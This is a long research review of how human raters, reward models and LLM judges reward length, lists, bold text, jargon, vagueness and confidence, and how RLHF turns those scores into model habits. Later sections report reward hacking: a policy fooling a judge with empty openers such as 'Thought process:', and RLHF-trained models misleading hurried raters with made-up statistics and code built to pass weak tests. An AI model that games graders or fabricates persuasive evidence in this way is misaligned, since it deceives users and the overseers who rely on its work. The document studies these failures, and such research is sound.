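Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt (2004) tested whether people judge work by the effort behind it, a habit they called the effort heuristic. In their first experiment, they gave all participants the same poem but told some that the poet had spent 4 hours on it and others 18 hours. The 18-hour group liked the poem more, thought it was better and expected a poetry magazine to pay more for it.

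The next experiment used two abstract paintings by the same artist. Half of the participants heard that one had taken 4 hours and the other 26, and the rest heard the reverse. People tended to prefer whichever painting they believed had taken longer. Self-described art experts relied on the stated hours as much as novices did, so some knowledge of a field may not stop a rater from judging work by how long it seems to have taken.

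A third experiment bears most directly on raters who can't verify an answer. Participants judged a piece of medieval armour from a photograph. Some believed the blacksmith had needed 15 hours to make it, and others believed 110. The stated hours affected their ratings more when the photograph was blurred and gave them less to judge by, as the formula predicts.

Later work makes the heuristic look less dependable. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Ziano and colleagues in 2023. They confirmed the painting result but not the poem result, and a second try at the poem gave mixed findings. They did not repeat the armour experiment.

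Cho and Schwarz's *Of great art and untalented artists* (2008) found that what people infer from the hours spent on an artwork depends on whether they have been exposed to the idea that good art takes effort or the idea that it takes talent. In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, the effect of effort even reversed. Undergraduates rated the creativity of twenty everyday drawings, and gave lower ratings when told a drawing had taken more effort.

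All these experimenters gave people information about the effort. Readers of a language model's answer get no such information, and probably know that the text took seconds to produce. They might still treat length and structure as signs of effort, out of a habit formed by reading human writing, but that needs a test with model-written text.

### Longer explanations and readers' confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test with 301 people. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the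 models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

Most participants couldn't check the answers. On the multiple-choice questions they also gave their own answer, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When the two differed, the participant was right 33% of the time and the model 39%.

In the main experiment on style, 179 of the participants saw explanations in nine versions, combining three levels of stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure") with three lengths. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest gave only the answer and the level of confidence, in a median of 9 words. Each model picked its answer before writing any explanation, so the long and short versions gave the same answer and could not differ in correctness.

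Readers were more confident in an answer with a long explanation than in one with a short explanation, and more confident with a short explanation than with none. The Bayes factor for long against short was 25, meaning that the data were 25 times as likely if length affected confidence as if it didn't. (This measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect.)

The extra words did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Readers averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and a Bayes factor of 0.23 favours there being no difference. The models' internal probabilities did much better, at 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained information about the models' reliability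 that the ordinary explanations didn't convey.

Hedging had the opposite effect to length. Readers trusted an answer less when the model wrote that it was "somewhat sure" than when it was "sure", and least when it was "not sure", with Bayes factors above 100 for every model. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

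These results concern belief rather than preference. A rater might trust a hedged answer less and still choose it for its honesty. The long explanations also contained more reasons, and some raised doubts and then resolved them. In one example about two colliding carts, the long "not sure" version began by questioning the answer and ended by confirming it. Such content may explain part of the effect of length.

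Steyvers and colleagues suspect that readers processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue. They also suggest that RLHF may have made explanations too convincing, since people tend to prefer detailed ones. Alternatively, they suggest, a model that has committed to an answer may continue with text that makes the answer look likely. Their experiments don't test either idea.

### Ratings of answers to the same prompt

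*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* is the best source of evidence about what people reward. It reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset of conversations between crowdworkers and language models. In the first turn of each conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 answers from 21 models, rated by 1,396 people in 35 countries.

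The researchers measured twelve features of each answer's text and estimated how each one related to the rating:

rating = conversation effect + Σ βₖ · featureₖ + model effect + position effect + error

The conversation effect accounts for everything that the answers to one prompt have in common, including the topic and the rater's generosity. The model effect accounts for the general popularity of the model that wrote the answer, and the position effect accounts for the answer's place on the screen. Each β is the change in rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in a feature, with the other features held constant. The table gives eight of the twelve coefficients.

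| Feature | How the researchers measured it | Rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Logarithm of the word count | +5.56 |
| Relevance | Similarity in meaning between answer and prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | Number of list, heading and bold lines | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Freedom from cut-off endings, repetition and invented dialogue | +1.58 |
| Viewpoints | Phrases such as "on the other hand" | +0.65 |
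| Caution | Phrases such as "be careful" and "it is important to note" | +0.05 |
| Density | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | −0.51 |
| Refusal or disclaimer | Phrases such as "as an AI" and "I cannot provide" | −2.14 |

Length had the strongest association with ratings (95% interval about 5.0 to 6.2 points). That is roughly a tenth of the typical 52-point gap between a participant's favourite and least favourite answers to a prompt. All twelve features, together with the model and position effects, explained only about a quarter of the variation in ratings within conversations.

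In later turns, participants compared two answers from the same model, which controlled better for differences between models. Longer answers still tended to get higher ratings, but the difference was smaller, at 1.84 points. Some of the larger first-turn figure may reflect other ways in which models' answers differ along with length. Two answers from one model also tend to be closer in length, so the two figures may not describe equal changes in length.

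Participants later rated their chosen answer on several qualities, including how "factual and informative" it was. Longer answers scored higher on this quality. A one-standard-deviation difference in length was associated with 0.09 standard deviations more perceived factuality when the researchers compared the chosen answer with its rivals, and with 0.16 when they used the chosen answer's own length. The density of numbers and names made almost no difference. Nobody checked the facts, so longer answers may only have seemed more factual. But the question also asked how informative the answer was, and a longer answer can be more informative without being more accurate.

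Caution phrases had little or no average effect on an answer's rating (95% interval −0.3 to 0.4), and they didn't make answers seem safer. Participants who said safety mattered a lot to them did not reliably reward caution phrases more than others did. The count includes both useful and pointless warnings without separating them, so the average may hide cases where raters welcomed a caveat and cases where it annoyed them.

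Raters in 2023 rewarded length and structure, but on average they gave caveats no credit and penalised disclaimers. If a stakes cue makes a model write longer answers with more headings, human ratings of this kind could be the cause. They probably don't explain any added caveats, which may come from rules that a developer wrote or from automated graders that score caveats more favourably.

### Topics, long prompts and stakes

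The reward for length also depended on the prompt. Conversations in PRISM were unguided, about the participant's values, or about a controversial topic. Length was associated with 1.68 more rating points in conversations on controversial topics than in unguided ones (standard error 0.41), and with 0.96 more in conversations about values (0.40). The association also grew by 1.38 points for each additional standard deviation of prompt length (0.18).

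If the overall figure of 5.56 is roughly the average across the three kinds of conversation, length was worth about 4.8 points in unguided conversations and 6.4 on controversial topics, an increase of about a third. The effect of length on human ratings would then vary with context by about as much as the simple model of answer length assumed. In that model, a 50% increase in the reward per word after a stakes cue could more than triple the gap in length between incentive and neutral prompts.

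Raters valued a sign of care more after some prompts than after others, which is the closest available evidence of a preference that depends on stakes. Controversial topics are also more serious than most small talk, and someone who writes a long prompt may care more about the reply.

This still isn't a preference that depends on stakes, because the prompts asked for different things. A question about a disputed subject calls for several points of view, which take space to set out, and participants did perceive longer answers as covering more viewpoints. A long prompt usually contains more to respond to. Someone who asks a model about a political dispute may also have nothing to gain or lose from the answer.

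Raters' responses to the other signs of care don't fit a general taste for diligence. On controversial topics, the estimated reward fell by 0.54 points for lists and headings and rose by 0.41 for caution phrases, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. The penalty for refusals and disclaimers shrank by 1.18 points, perhaps because people accept that a model should decline to take sides. Longer prompts raised the reward for caution phrases by 0.49 points per standard deviation, the only result for these phrases that somewhat supports the preference-training view.

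The same pattern could arise because answers to controversial questions are hard to check. These questions often have no agreed answer, so the formula for the rational rater predicts more weight on signs of effort even if stakes play no role.

The direct test proposed for reward models, which adds a stakes cue and leaves the answers unchanged, would also work with human raters. If its estimates were as precise as PRISM's for controversial topics, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.1 points in the reward for length, which is roughly a quarter of the reward estimated for unguided conversations.

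### Padding or substance

The PRISM results are only correlations, and the answers were short by current standards. Their median length was 57 words, and about one in eight stopped mid-sentence because of a length cap. Participants may have preferred longer answers simply because those answers were more complete. Their written comments support this, since 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers and only 7% asked for shorter ones. The models in *Motivation in Large Language Models* typically wrote several times as much, and people who prefer 100 words to 50 may not prefer 800 to 400.

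Length does not dominate every collection of human choices. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) studied reward models trained on HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons from Anthropic. They report that features such as length had weak effects individually but influenced the results in combination. This evidence about raters is indirect, because it comes from models trained on their choices, but it is a reason not to assume that the PRISM figure applies to all human raters.

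People also differ in how much they reward length. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations rewarded length less in their ratings. For each standard deviation that their comments shifted towards wanting shorter answers, the reward for length was 0.78 points lower. The difference was 0.68 points when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations, so the link isn't just people describing ratings they had already given. Oddly, comments from the same conversation showed no clear link.

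If people's preferences for length follow a bell curve, the researchers' estimates of how much those preferences vary imply that about 9% of participants preferred shorter answers. A single reward model trained on everyone's ratings would still learn to favour length, and a language model trained with it would write longer answers for those people too.

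## What reward models reward: length, structure and hedging

A reward model may weight the signs of care differently from the people whose choices it was trained on. It can exaggerate a weak pattern in the data, and its developers can correct for one sign of care while overlooking another. Reward models are also easier to experiment on than people, because a researcher can change one feature of an answer, keep the rest nearly the same and measure how the score changes.

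### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) argued early on that RLHF mostly taught models to write more. They trained a small Llama model on three sets of preferences. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens with human choices between answers to open questions, from 203 to 257 with upvotes on technical questions, and from 59 to 94 with machine-made comparisons of conversational replies.

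The reward rose too, and they wanted to know how much of the rise came from length alone. They sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared answers from before and after training within each band:

share of the gain not due to length = average gain within bands / total gain

The share of the gain that length did not explain was about 2% (0.02/0.82) for the open questions, 27% for the conversational replies and 53% for the technical questions. Length therefore explained most of the gain in the first two settings. The 2% is somewhat unreliable because few answers from before and after training fell into the same length bands. It rose to 15% when a stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together.

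They then discarded the reward model and rewarded nothing but length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The length-only reward is highest when an answer hits a chosen target length. On the open questions, automated judges preferred answers from the model trained on it to the starting model's answers 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. On the other two sets, length-only training did one point better than ordinary RLHF. Any bias the judges had toward longer answers can't fully explain these results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on the open questions, even though those answers were longer than the ones from length-only training.

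The raters only slightly preferred longer answers, choosing them 55.7% of the time in the open questions, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same prompt. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward model learned little from most of the comparisons and made its most confident predictions, right or wrong, on pairs where it could rely on length. Balancing the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones removed the correlation, but it also cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance.

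Developers have worked against length bias since then, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models on school mathematics problems. A small Llama model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect answer per problem. The correct answers averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct answer to explain more and spell out every step, which raised the average to 477 words. A reward model that scored only correctness would prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer was the original or the longer rewrite.

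| Reward model | Short correct answer wins | Long correct answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant, 2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The old DeBERTa model couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones when they were of similar length, but it chose the right answer 84% of the time when that answer was long. The four newer models' accuracy fell by 7.5 to 25 points when the correct answer was long, so they often gave a higher score to a shorter, wrong answer. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. Some of the drop may be justified, since the rewriting model could have added mistakes or tedious padding. But the long answers also showed more of their steps, which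 should have raised their scores if the preference-training view is right.

On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, the same four models still give longer answers higher scores, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. But these figures pool answers to different prompts, and some prompts both call for longer answers and attract higher scores. Preference training depends only on differences between answers to the same prompt. When Fein and colleagues generated 64 answers to each of several hundred everyday requests, the correlation within prompts averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models. Under the covariance approximation from the sycophancy research, a correlation of 0.10 would lengthen answers about a seventh as much as the 0.72 correlation from 2023, other things being equal.

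Pooled figures can also mislead developers who try to fix the length bias. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published correction that estimates how reward rises with length across all prompts and subtracts the trend. It cut the average pooled correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, all four leading reward models now gave lower scores to longer answers, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

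Length bias depends on the reward model. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) found that FsfairX, a model from 2024, picked the better answer 95% of the time when it was longer and 78% when it was shorter. The figures were 90% and 89% for GRM, a smaller model, and 97% and 96% for a model with 70 billion parameters.

### Lists, bold text and other formatting

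Formatting is easier to isolate than length because one can often remove it without changing the words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected answers that contained a pattern such as bold text or a list, removed the pattern, and had seven automated judges compare the two versions, using 200 pairs for each pattern. An unbiased judge would prefer each version about half the time.

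Six of the seven judges preferred the version with bold text, choosing it in 77.5% to 99% of pairs (89.5% for GPT-4 Turbo). Preferences for lists varied more. Two judges were indifferent, GPT-4 Turbo chose the list in 76% of pairs, and one reward model did so in 93.5%. People share some of this preference but seem to hold it less strongly. In votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, 39% of the winning answers contained a list, compared with 32% of the losing ones. In a large set of GPT-4's choices, 43% of the winning answers contained bold text, compared with 17% of the losing ones.

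One of the seven judges was a version of FsfairX that its developers had trained further on data designed to remove several known biases, though not biases towards formatting. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how little data it takes to create such a preference. They removed every comparison containing a list from a dataset of at most 71,600 pairs and trained a reward model on the rest. The model preferred lists in 51% of test pairs. They then added pairs in which an answer with a list beat the same answer without one. When these made up 0.14% of the data, or roughly 100 pairs, the preference rose to 71.5%. At 0.70%, or roughly 500 pairs, it reached 77.5%. For bold text, the same share of added pairs raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%.

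The added pairs were so effective partly because nothing in the data contradicted them. The researchers had removed all the ordinary comparisons involving lists, and every added pair favored the list. Real datasets contain many comparisons in which a list loses. Still, the experiment shows that a reward model can learn a strong preference from a small share of its training data. In principle, a few hundred comparisons in which careful-looking answers won after important-sounding requests might teach it to prefer such answers when the stakes seem high. But the reward model in this experiment learned to prefer lists on any prompt, so the result doesn't show how easily one would learn a preference that depends on the stakes.

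### When style competes with substance

A reward model's preference for a more elaborate style can outweigh correctness when the two conflict. RM-Bench, another test of reward models, checks for this by varying the style of right and wrong answers. Shinoda and colleagues report that three reward models chose the right answer 87% to 93% of the time when it had the more elaborate style, but only 46% to 52% of the time, about chance, when the wrong answer did. The largest of the three, with 70 billion weights, had the best record on another popular benchmark but scored only 52% in the latter case.

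*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found similar accuracy, between 45% and 60%, for five other reward models on the hard part of RM-Bench. The paper also includes a test built from Chatbot Arena votes in which style conflicts with the human choice. On this test the same models agreed with people only 20% to 51% of the time. This second result is harder to interpret, because a test made of cases where people went against style penalises any grader that favours style, even one that favours it as much as people usually do. The RM-Bench result doesn't have this problem, because the preferred answers in RM-Bench are better in content.

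These accuracy figures also don't show how large the preference is. In an example from Shinoda and colleagues, FsfairX compared two explanations of why leaves change colour. One is longer, has bold text and several paragraphs, and invents an "autumn hormone". The other is short, plain and correct. FsfairX scored the wrong answer higher, at −3.0312 against −3.0468. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that 0.0156 lead into a predicted preference of only 50.4%. A benchmark counts this as a complete failure, but so small a lead would have almost no effect on a policy in training. The example still shows that the formatting made up for an invented fact.

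### Confident generalities and jargon

Whether it is a mistake for a reward model to favour a feature depends on what people want. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared reward models with people on five features: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. They used counterfactual pairs, meaning two answers that differ as far as possible in only one feature. Producing a pair took two rewrites:

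1. A language model rewrote an answer to strengthen the feature, for example by adding technical terms.
2. It then rewrote the result to take the feature out again.

The researchers compare the two rewritten answers with each other. If they had compared one rewrite with the original answer, any general effect of machine rewriting, such as smoother grammar, would have appeared in only one of the two.

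Three people judged each of the 100 pairs for each feature, and the majority decided. The researchers then computed the skew, which is how often a model preferred the version with more of the feature, and the miscalibration, which is how often its choice differed from the human majority's. A model that chose at random would have a miscalibration of about 50%.

Models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs. People did so about equally often, and the four reward models in the study disagreed with them in only about 15% of cases, so rewarding lists mostly matched these people's preferences. Models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs. With so few pairs, that is barely distinguishable from an even split. The longer versions also added some information. In the paper's example, a sentence on the benefits of exercise gains details such as a duration of 30 minutes a day.

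The reward models did worst on vagueness and jargon, with a miscalibration above 50% for both. Vagueness means making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. For example, a specific answer might explain that exercise lowers the risk of diabetes by reducing visceral fat, while a vague one lists weight, body composition, health and well-being. The researchers tested vagueness mostly with questions about language-processing research, which call for precise answers. Reward models scored the vague answer higher far more often than people preferred it. Three language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also favoured vague answers much more than people did.

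Some of this may have come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, answers with jargon beat answers without it 54.4% of the time. As with length in 2023, the reward models seem to have turned a slight imbalance into a strong preference. Across the five features and the test pairs, the average correlation between a feature and the preferred answer was 0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

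To reduce these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, rewrote the losing answer to add it, and trained the reward models further on the results. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no loss on a general benchmark. The average conceals improvements on some features and deterioration on others:

| Feature | Change in miscalibration, percentage points |
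|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

This pattern makes sense given the method. The feature only ever appears in the losing answer of the added examples, so a reward model can learn to penalise the feature itself. That helps when the model rewarded the feature too much, as with vagueness, but does harm when its preferences already matched people's, as with structure. The last two changes are small enough that, with 100 pairs, they could be due to chance, but they are in the expected direction.

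### Expressed doubt

The preference-training view counts hedging among the signs of care that training might reward. For plain expressions of doubt, the evidence from reward models points the other way. Fein and colleagues compared answers that began "The answer is" with the same answers introduced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They used multiple-choice questions from four datasets covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. A good reward model, they argue, should rank the answers in this order:

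correct ≥ correct with doubt ≥ incorrect with doubt ≥ incorrect

Expressing doubt makes a correct answer slightly less useful and an incorrect one less misleading, so a doubtful correct answer should still score higher than a confident incorrect one. The reward models didn't consistently follow this order. The first column of figures in the table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost, averaged over the four datasets, when only the correct answer opened with doubt. The other two columns give results for mathematics alone.

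| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer expresses doubt | Doubtful correct answer beats confident wrong one | Doubtful wrong answer beats confident wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | 32.0% | 26.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 25.4% | 1.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 47.1% | 3.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 35.1% | 5.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 26.5% | 0.7% |

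The average loss was 22.6 points. In mathematics, every model preferred a confident wrong answer to a doubtful right one more than half the time. Every model also preferred confident wrong answers to doubtful wrong ones overall. The only exception on an individual dataset was AllenAI-Llama-8B, which preferred the doubtful wrong answer 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong answers.

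Skywork-Llama-8B penalized hedging even on questions it got wrong, where the penalty may be harder to excuse because doubt is more appropriate. When it had ranked the correct answer above the wrong ones, it scored the direct form of that answer higher than the hedged form in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset. When it had ranked the answers incorrectly, it still scored the direct form higher in 87% to 100% of cases.

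The penalty turned out to be fairly easy to remove. A reward model converts a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, h, just before it computes the score. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists over doubtful answers and over direct ones, and took the difference as a direction p that stands for doubt. They then subtracted the part of h that lies along p:

h′ = h − (p · h)p

In many reward models the last step is linear, so that the score is r = w · h + b for fixed weights w and a constant b. The new score is then

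r′ = r − (p · h)(w · p)

The correction is the amount of doubt in the answer, p · h, multiplied by the model's weight on doubt, w · p. It reduced the penalty for correct answers that express doubt from 22.6 points to about zero, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The penalty had evidently contributed little to distinguishing good answers from bad ones on that benchmark.

The original comparison used a single fixed sentence, so the reward models might have been reacting to its particular wording. A further check on RewardBench 2, where answers express uncertainty in many different ways or not at all, suggests a broader pattern. The correction changed which answer the reward models preferred in 257 comparisons. GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred answers 3.29 out of 10 for uncertainty, against 2.40 for the previously preferred ones. The difference is modest but very unlikely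 to be due to chance.

This penalty for doubt may explain why, as described earlier, a length penalty made a small Llama model more confident and less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues expect such a shift because hedges add words and reward models score confident answers higher. They trained the model against Skywork-Llama-8B, which on average loses 27.1 points of accuracy when a correct answer expresses doubt. Their strongest length penalty subtracted eight points of reward per 100 tokens, so a ten-token expression of doubt would lose 0.8 points for its length, in addition to whatever the reward model deducted for the doubt itself. But confidence didn't rise without the length penalty, so a reward model's penalty for doubt doesn't always make the policy more confident.

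### Where hedging can pay

Doubt can raise the reward when a grader checks an answer claim by claim. A caption that describes a dog as "possibly brown" is harder to mark wrong than one that calls it brown. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images by having a judge compare individual claims, includes a safeguard against this strategy:

R ← R · exp(−c · max(0, n_amb − n_free))

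Here n_amb is the number of ambiguous phrases in the caption, and n_free is an allowance that grows with the caption's length. With c set to 0.1, two phrases above the allowance reduce the reward by 18% and five reduce it by 39%. The developers chose this setting without tuning it. They intended it to discourage systematic hedging while tolerating occasional uncertainty. Rubric graders that check separate facts might create a similar incentive.

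A vague answer avoids being wrong in another way, by making claims too broad to check, and it can do this without expressing any doubt. The vague answer about exercise states every claim flatly. This helps explain how reward models can favour vagueness and penalise doubt at the same time, which would seem contradictory to someone who counts both as hedging.

Boilerplate caveats, such as advice to see a doctor or a reminder that circumstances vary, differ from expressions of doubt. A model can give a dose with complete confidence and then recommend consulting a pharmacist. None of these experiments added such a caveat to an otherwise unchanged answer, so the penalty for doubt may not apply to boilerplate caveats.

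### Empty signs of reasoning

Automated judges sometimes reward answers that announce reasoning but contain none. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each of the policy's answers with a reference solution and rewarded matches. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because it had learned to write only openers such as "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking correct.

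The researchers then gave a range of judges ten responses that contained no answer, in reply to questions from five benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning. Some were reasoning openers, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step," and others were just a blank space or a single punctuation mark. Each judge also received the question and the reference answer, and every "yes" was a mistake. GPT-4o accepted the step-by-step opener as a correct solution to 53.6% of school mathematics problems.

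GPT-4o also accepted a blank space for 35.9% of the same problems, so an apparent reward for visible diligence may not fully explain this result. The table averages the published error rates over the five benchmarks, separately for the four wordless responses and the three English reasoning openers.

| Judge | Blank or punctuation marked correct | English opener marked correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 28% |
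| GPT-o1 | 4% | 12% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63% | 80% |
| Llama 3 70B | 86% | 78% |

If the judges had only missed the lack of an answer, they would have accepted blanks and openers at about the same rate. Claude 4 Sonnet did, and Llama 3 70B accepted blanks more often. GPT-4o and GPT-o1 accepted openers about three times as often as blanks, so the appearance of reasoning seems to have made them more likely to accept a response with no answer.

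When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's error rate on school mathematics fell from 87.6% to zero. The basic failure may be that a judge that can see the question solves it, finds that its own solution matches the reference and reports a match, without giving much weight to the response. Asking the judges to reason before deciding did not reliably fix this. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average error rate from 67% to 51%, but raised a smaller version's from 13% to 40%.

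Training did work. The researchers cut 20,000 machine-written solutions down to their first sentences, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to a dedicated judge's training data. The judge's average error rate on the ten empty responses was 0.1%, and its verdicts on ordinary answers still closely matched people's.

Unlike the reward models in the other experiments, these judges compare a response with a known solution and answer yes or no. Their mistakes don't show that a reward model without a reference solution would give extra points for an opener. Zhao and colleagues also tested only phrases that begin a piece of reasoning, leaving cues that tend to come at the end, such as signs of self-verification, for later work. It is therefore still an open question whether reward models score an answer higher when it includes a false claim that it was double-checked, although such a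 claim bears more directly on a display of care than almost any other feature.

### The style that these scores favour

Current reward models favour formatting more consistently than any other visible sign of diligence. Bold text and lists raise scores in most tested models, sometimes by enough to offset an error. Extra length raises scores in older models, but it has little effect in several leading ones and lowers the score of a correct mathematics answer. Expressing doubt almost always lowers the score.

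A policy that followed these scores would write well-organised, confident answers with technical vocabulary and broad claims, and would seldom admit uncertainty. Many readers would call such answers professional, but they differ somewhat from the thoroughness that the preference-training view describes, which includes extra caveats and visible double-checking. Reward models like these could be the cause if a stakes cue makes a model add headings, but probably not if it makes the model express more doubt, unless the cue itself reverses the penalty for expressing uncertainty. The reward models behind the major commercial assistants are private, and their developers may have corrected for different features.

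## How training turns graders' preferences into behaviour

A reward model's scores suggest which habits training would encourage, but researchers have to train a policy and compare its answers before and after to find out which habits it acquires. They have done this with rewards based on human judgement, with rubric graders, with a penalty on length, and with training applied to written reasoning. None of these experiments varied what the prompt said about stakes, so they test whether training makes rewarded signs of care more common, but not whether mentioning stakes triggers them.

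### Persuading hurried raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, September 2024) describes an early test with real people, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by picking one of two options and arguing for it. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the problem's tests (34 on average).

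The researchers started with two models of 7 billion weights, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek Coder for programming, and taught them the tasks from examples. Further training then used one of three rewards:

- a task-specific reward model for reading, which had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments;
- a general reward model for reading, which had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena;
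- a simple rule for programming, which rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

The programming rule imitated the way people check code. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with the two-test rule (0.59) than with true correctness (0.49).

Forty-five people then judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. The 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer, and the ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts.

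| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong verdicts, before | Wrong verdicts, after | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely increased with any of the three rewards, so almost none of the extra approval came from answers being correct more often. With the task-specific reward, people's verdicts on the reading answers became less accurate than a coin toss. The scoring slightly exaggerates their inaccuracy, because Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as disagreement with the model, so doubt about a correct answer counted as a mistake.

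The figures also reveal what kind of mistake became more common. If correctness stays the same, an extra approval of a wrong answer adds one approval and one mistake, while an extra rejection of a correct answer removes one approval and adds one mistake. Averaging the two changes therefore leaves only the wrong approvals:

extra wrong approvals ≈ (rise in approvals + rise in mistakes) / 2

For programs this gives (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14.4 points, so nearly all the new mistakes were approvals of faulty programs. For reading with the task-specific reward it gives 10.8 of the 15.6 points. The other 4.8 came from rejecting or doubting correct answers, so training with that reward didn't simply make every answer more convincing.

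The raters did not put in less effort when judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes on the reading answers both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Yet 71% to 76% of the readers and nine of the ten programmers made mistakes more often. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, so the raters could only spot-check the arguments, and the result applies to people who are short of time.

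In the reading task, some of what persuaded the raters looked like diligence. One answer about open-access journals supported the wrong option with made-up economic statistics, and the rater agreed because of the "statement and statistics". The starting model also made up evidence, but it was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and some of the model's arguments switched from defending one option to defending the other. Training made the convincing fabrications and the consistent arguments more common. The formula for the best policy predicts this, since it describes training as only reweighting answers that the starting model could already write.

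The programs changed in the opposite direction. After training, those with errors had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters found them hard to follow and relied on their own tests. One such program passed every test a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The starting model's tidier attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%, and its error was easy to see. A tidy program looks more careful than a tangled one, but the reward depended only on two easy tests. Training therefore moved the policy towards whatever the grader checked, which in this case made its work look less careful.

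As a control, the researchers repeated the training with a reward for true correctness. The answers became more accurate, approval rose only slightly or fell, and wrong answers gained much less approval than with the other rewards. In the reading task, the explanations were often so unconvincing that people chose "unsure". Since the training method was the same, flaws in the original rewards probably caused the misleading answers. But the experiment used small models that are now old, and only two kinds of task.

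### Rubrics that reward inclusion

Rubric graders have become a common source of reward for questions without a single checkable answer. Each prompt comes with its own list of criteria, and the grader decides whether the answer meets each one. When every criterion describes something desirable, the reward is

reward = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the grader accepts that criterion and 0 if not.

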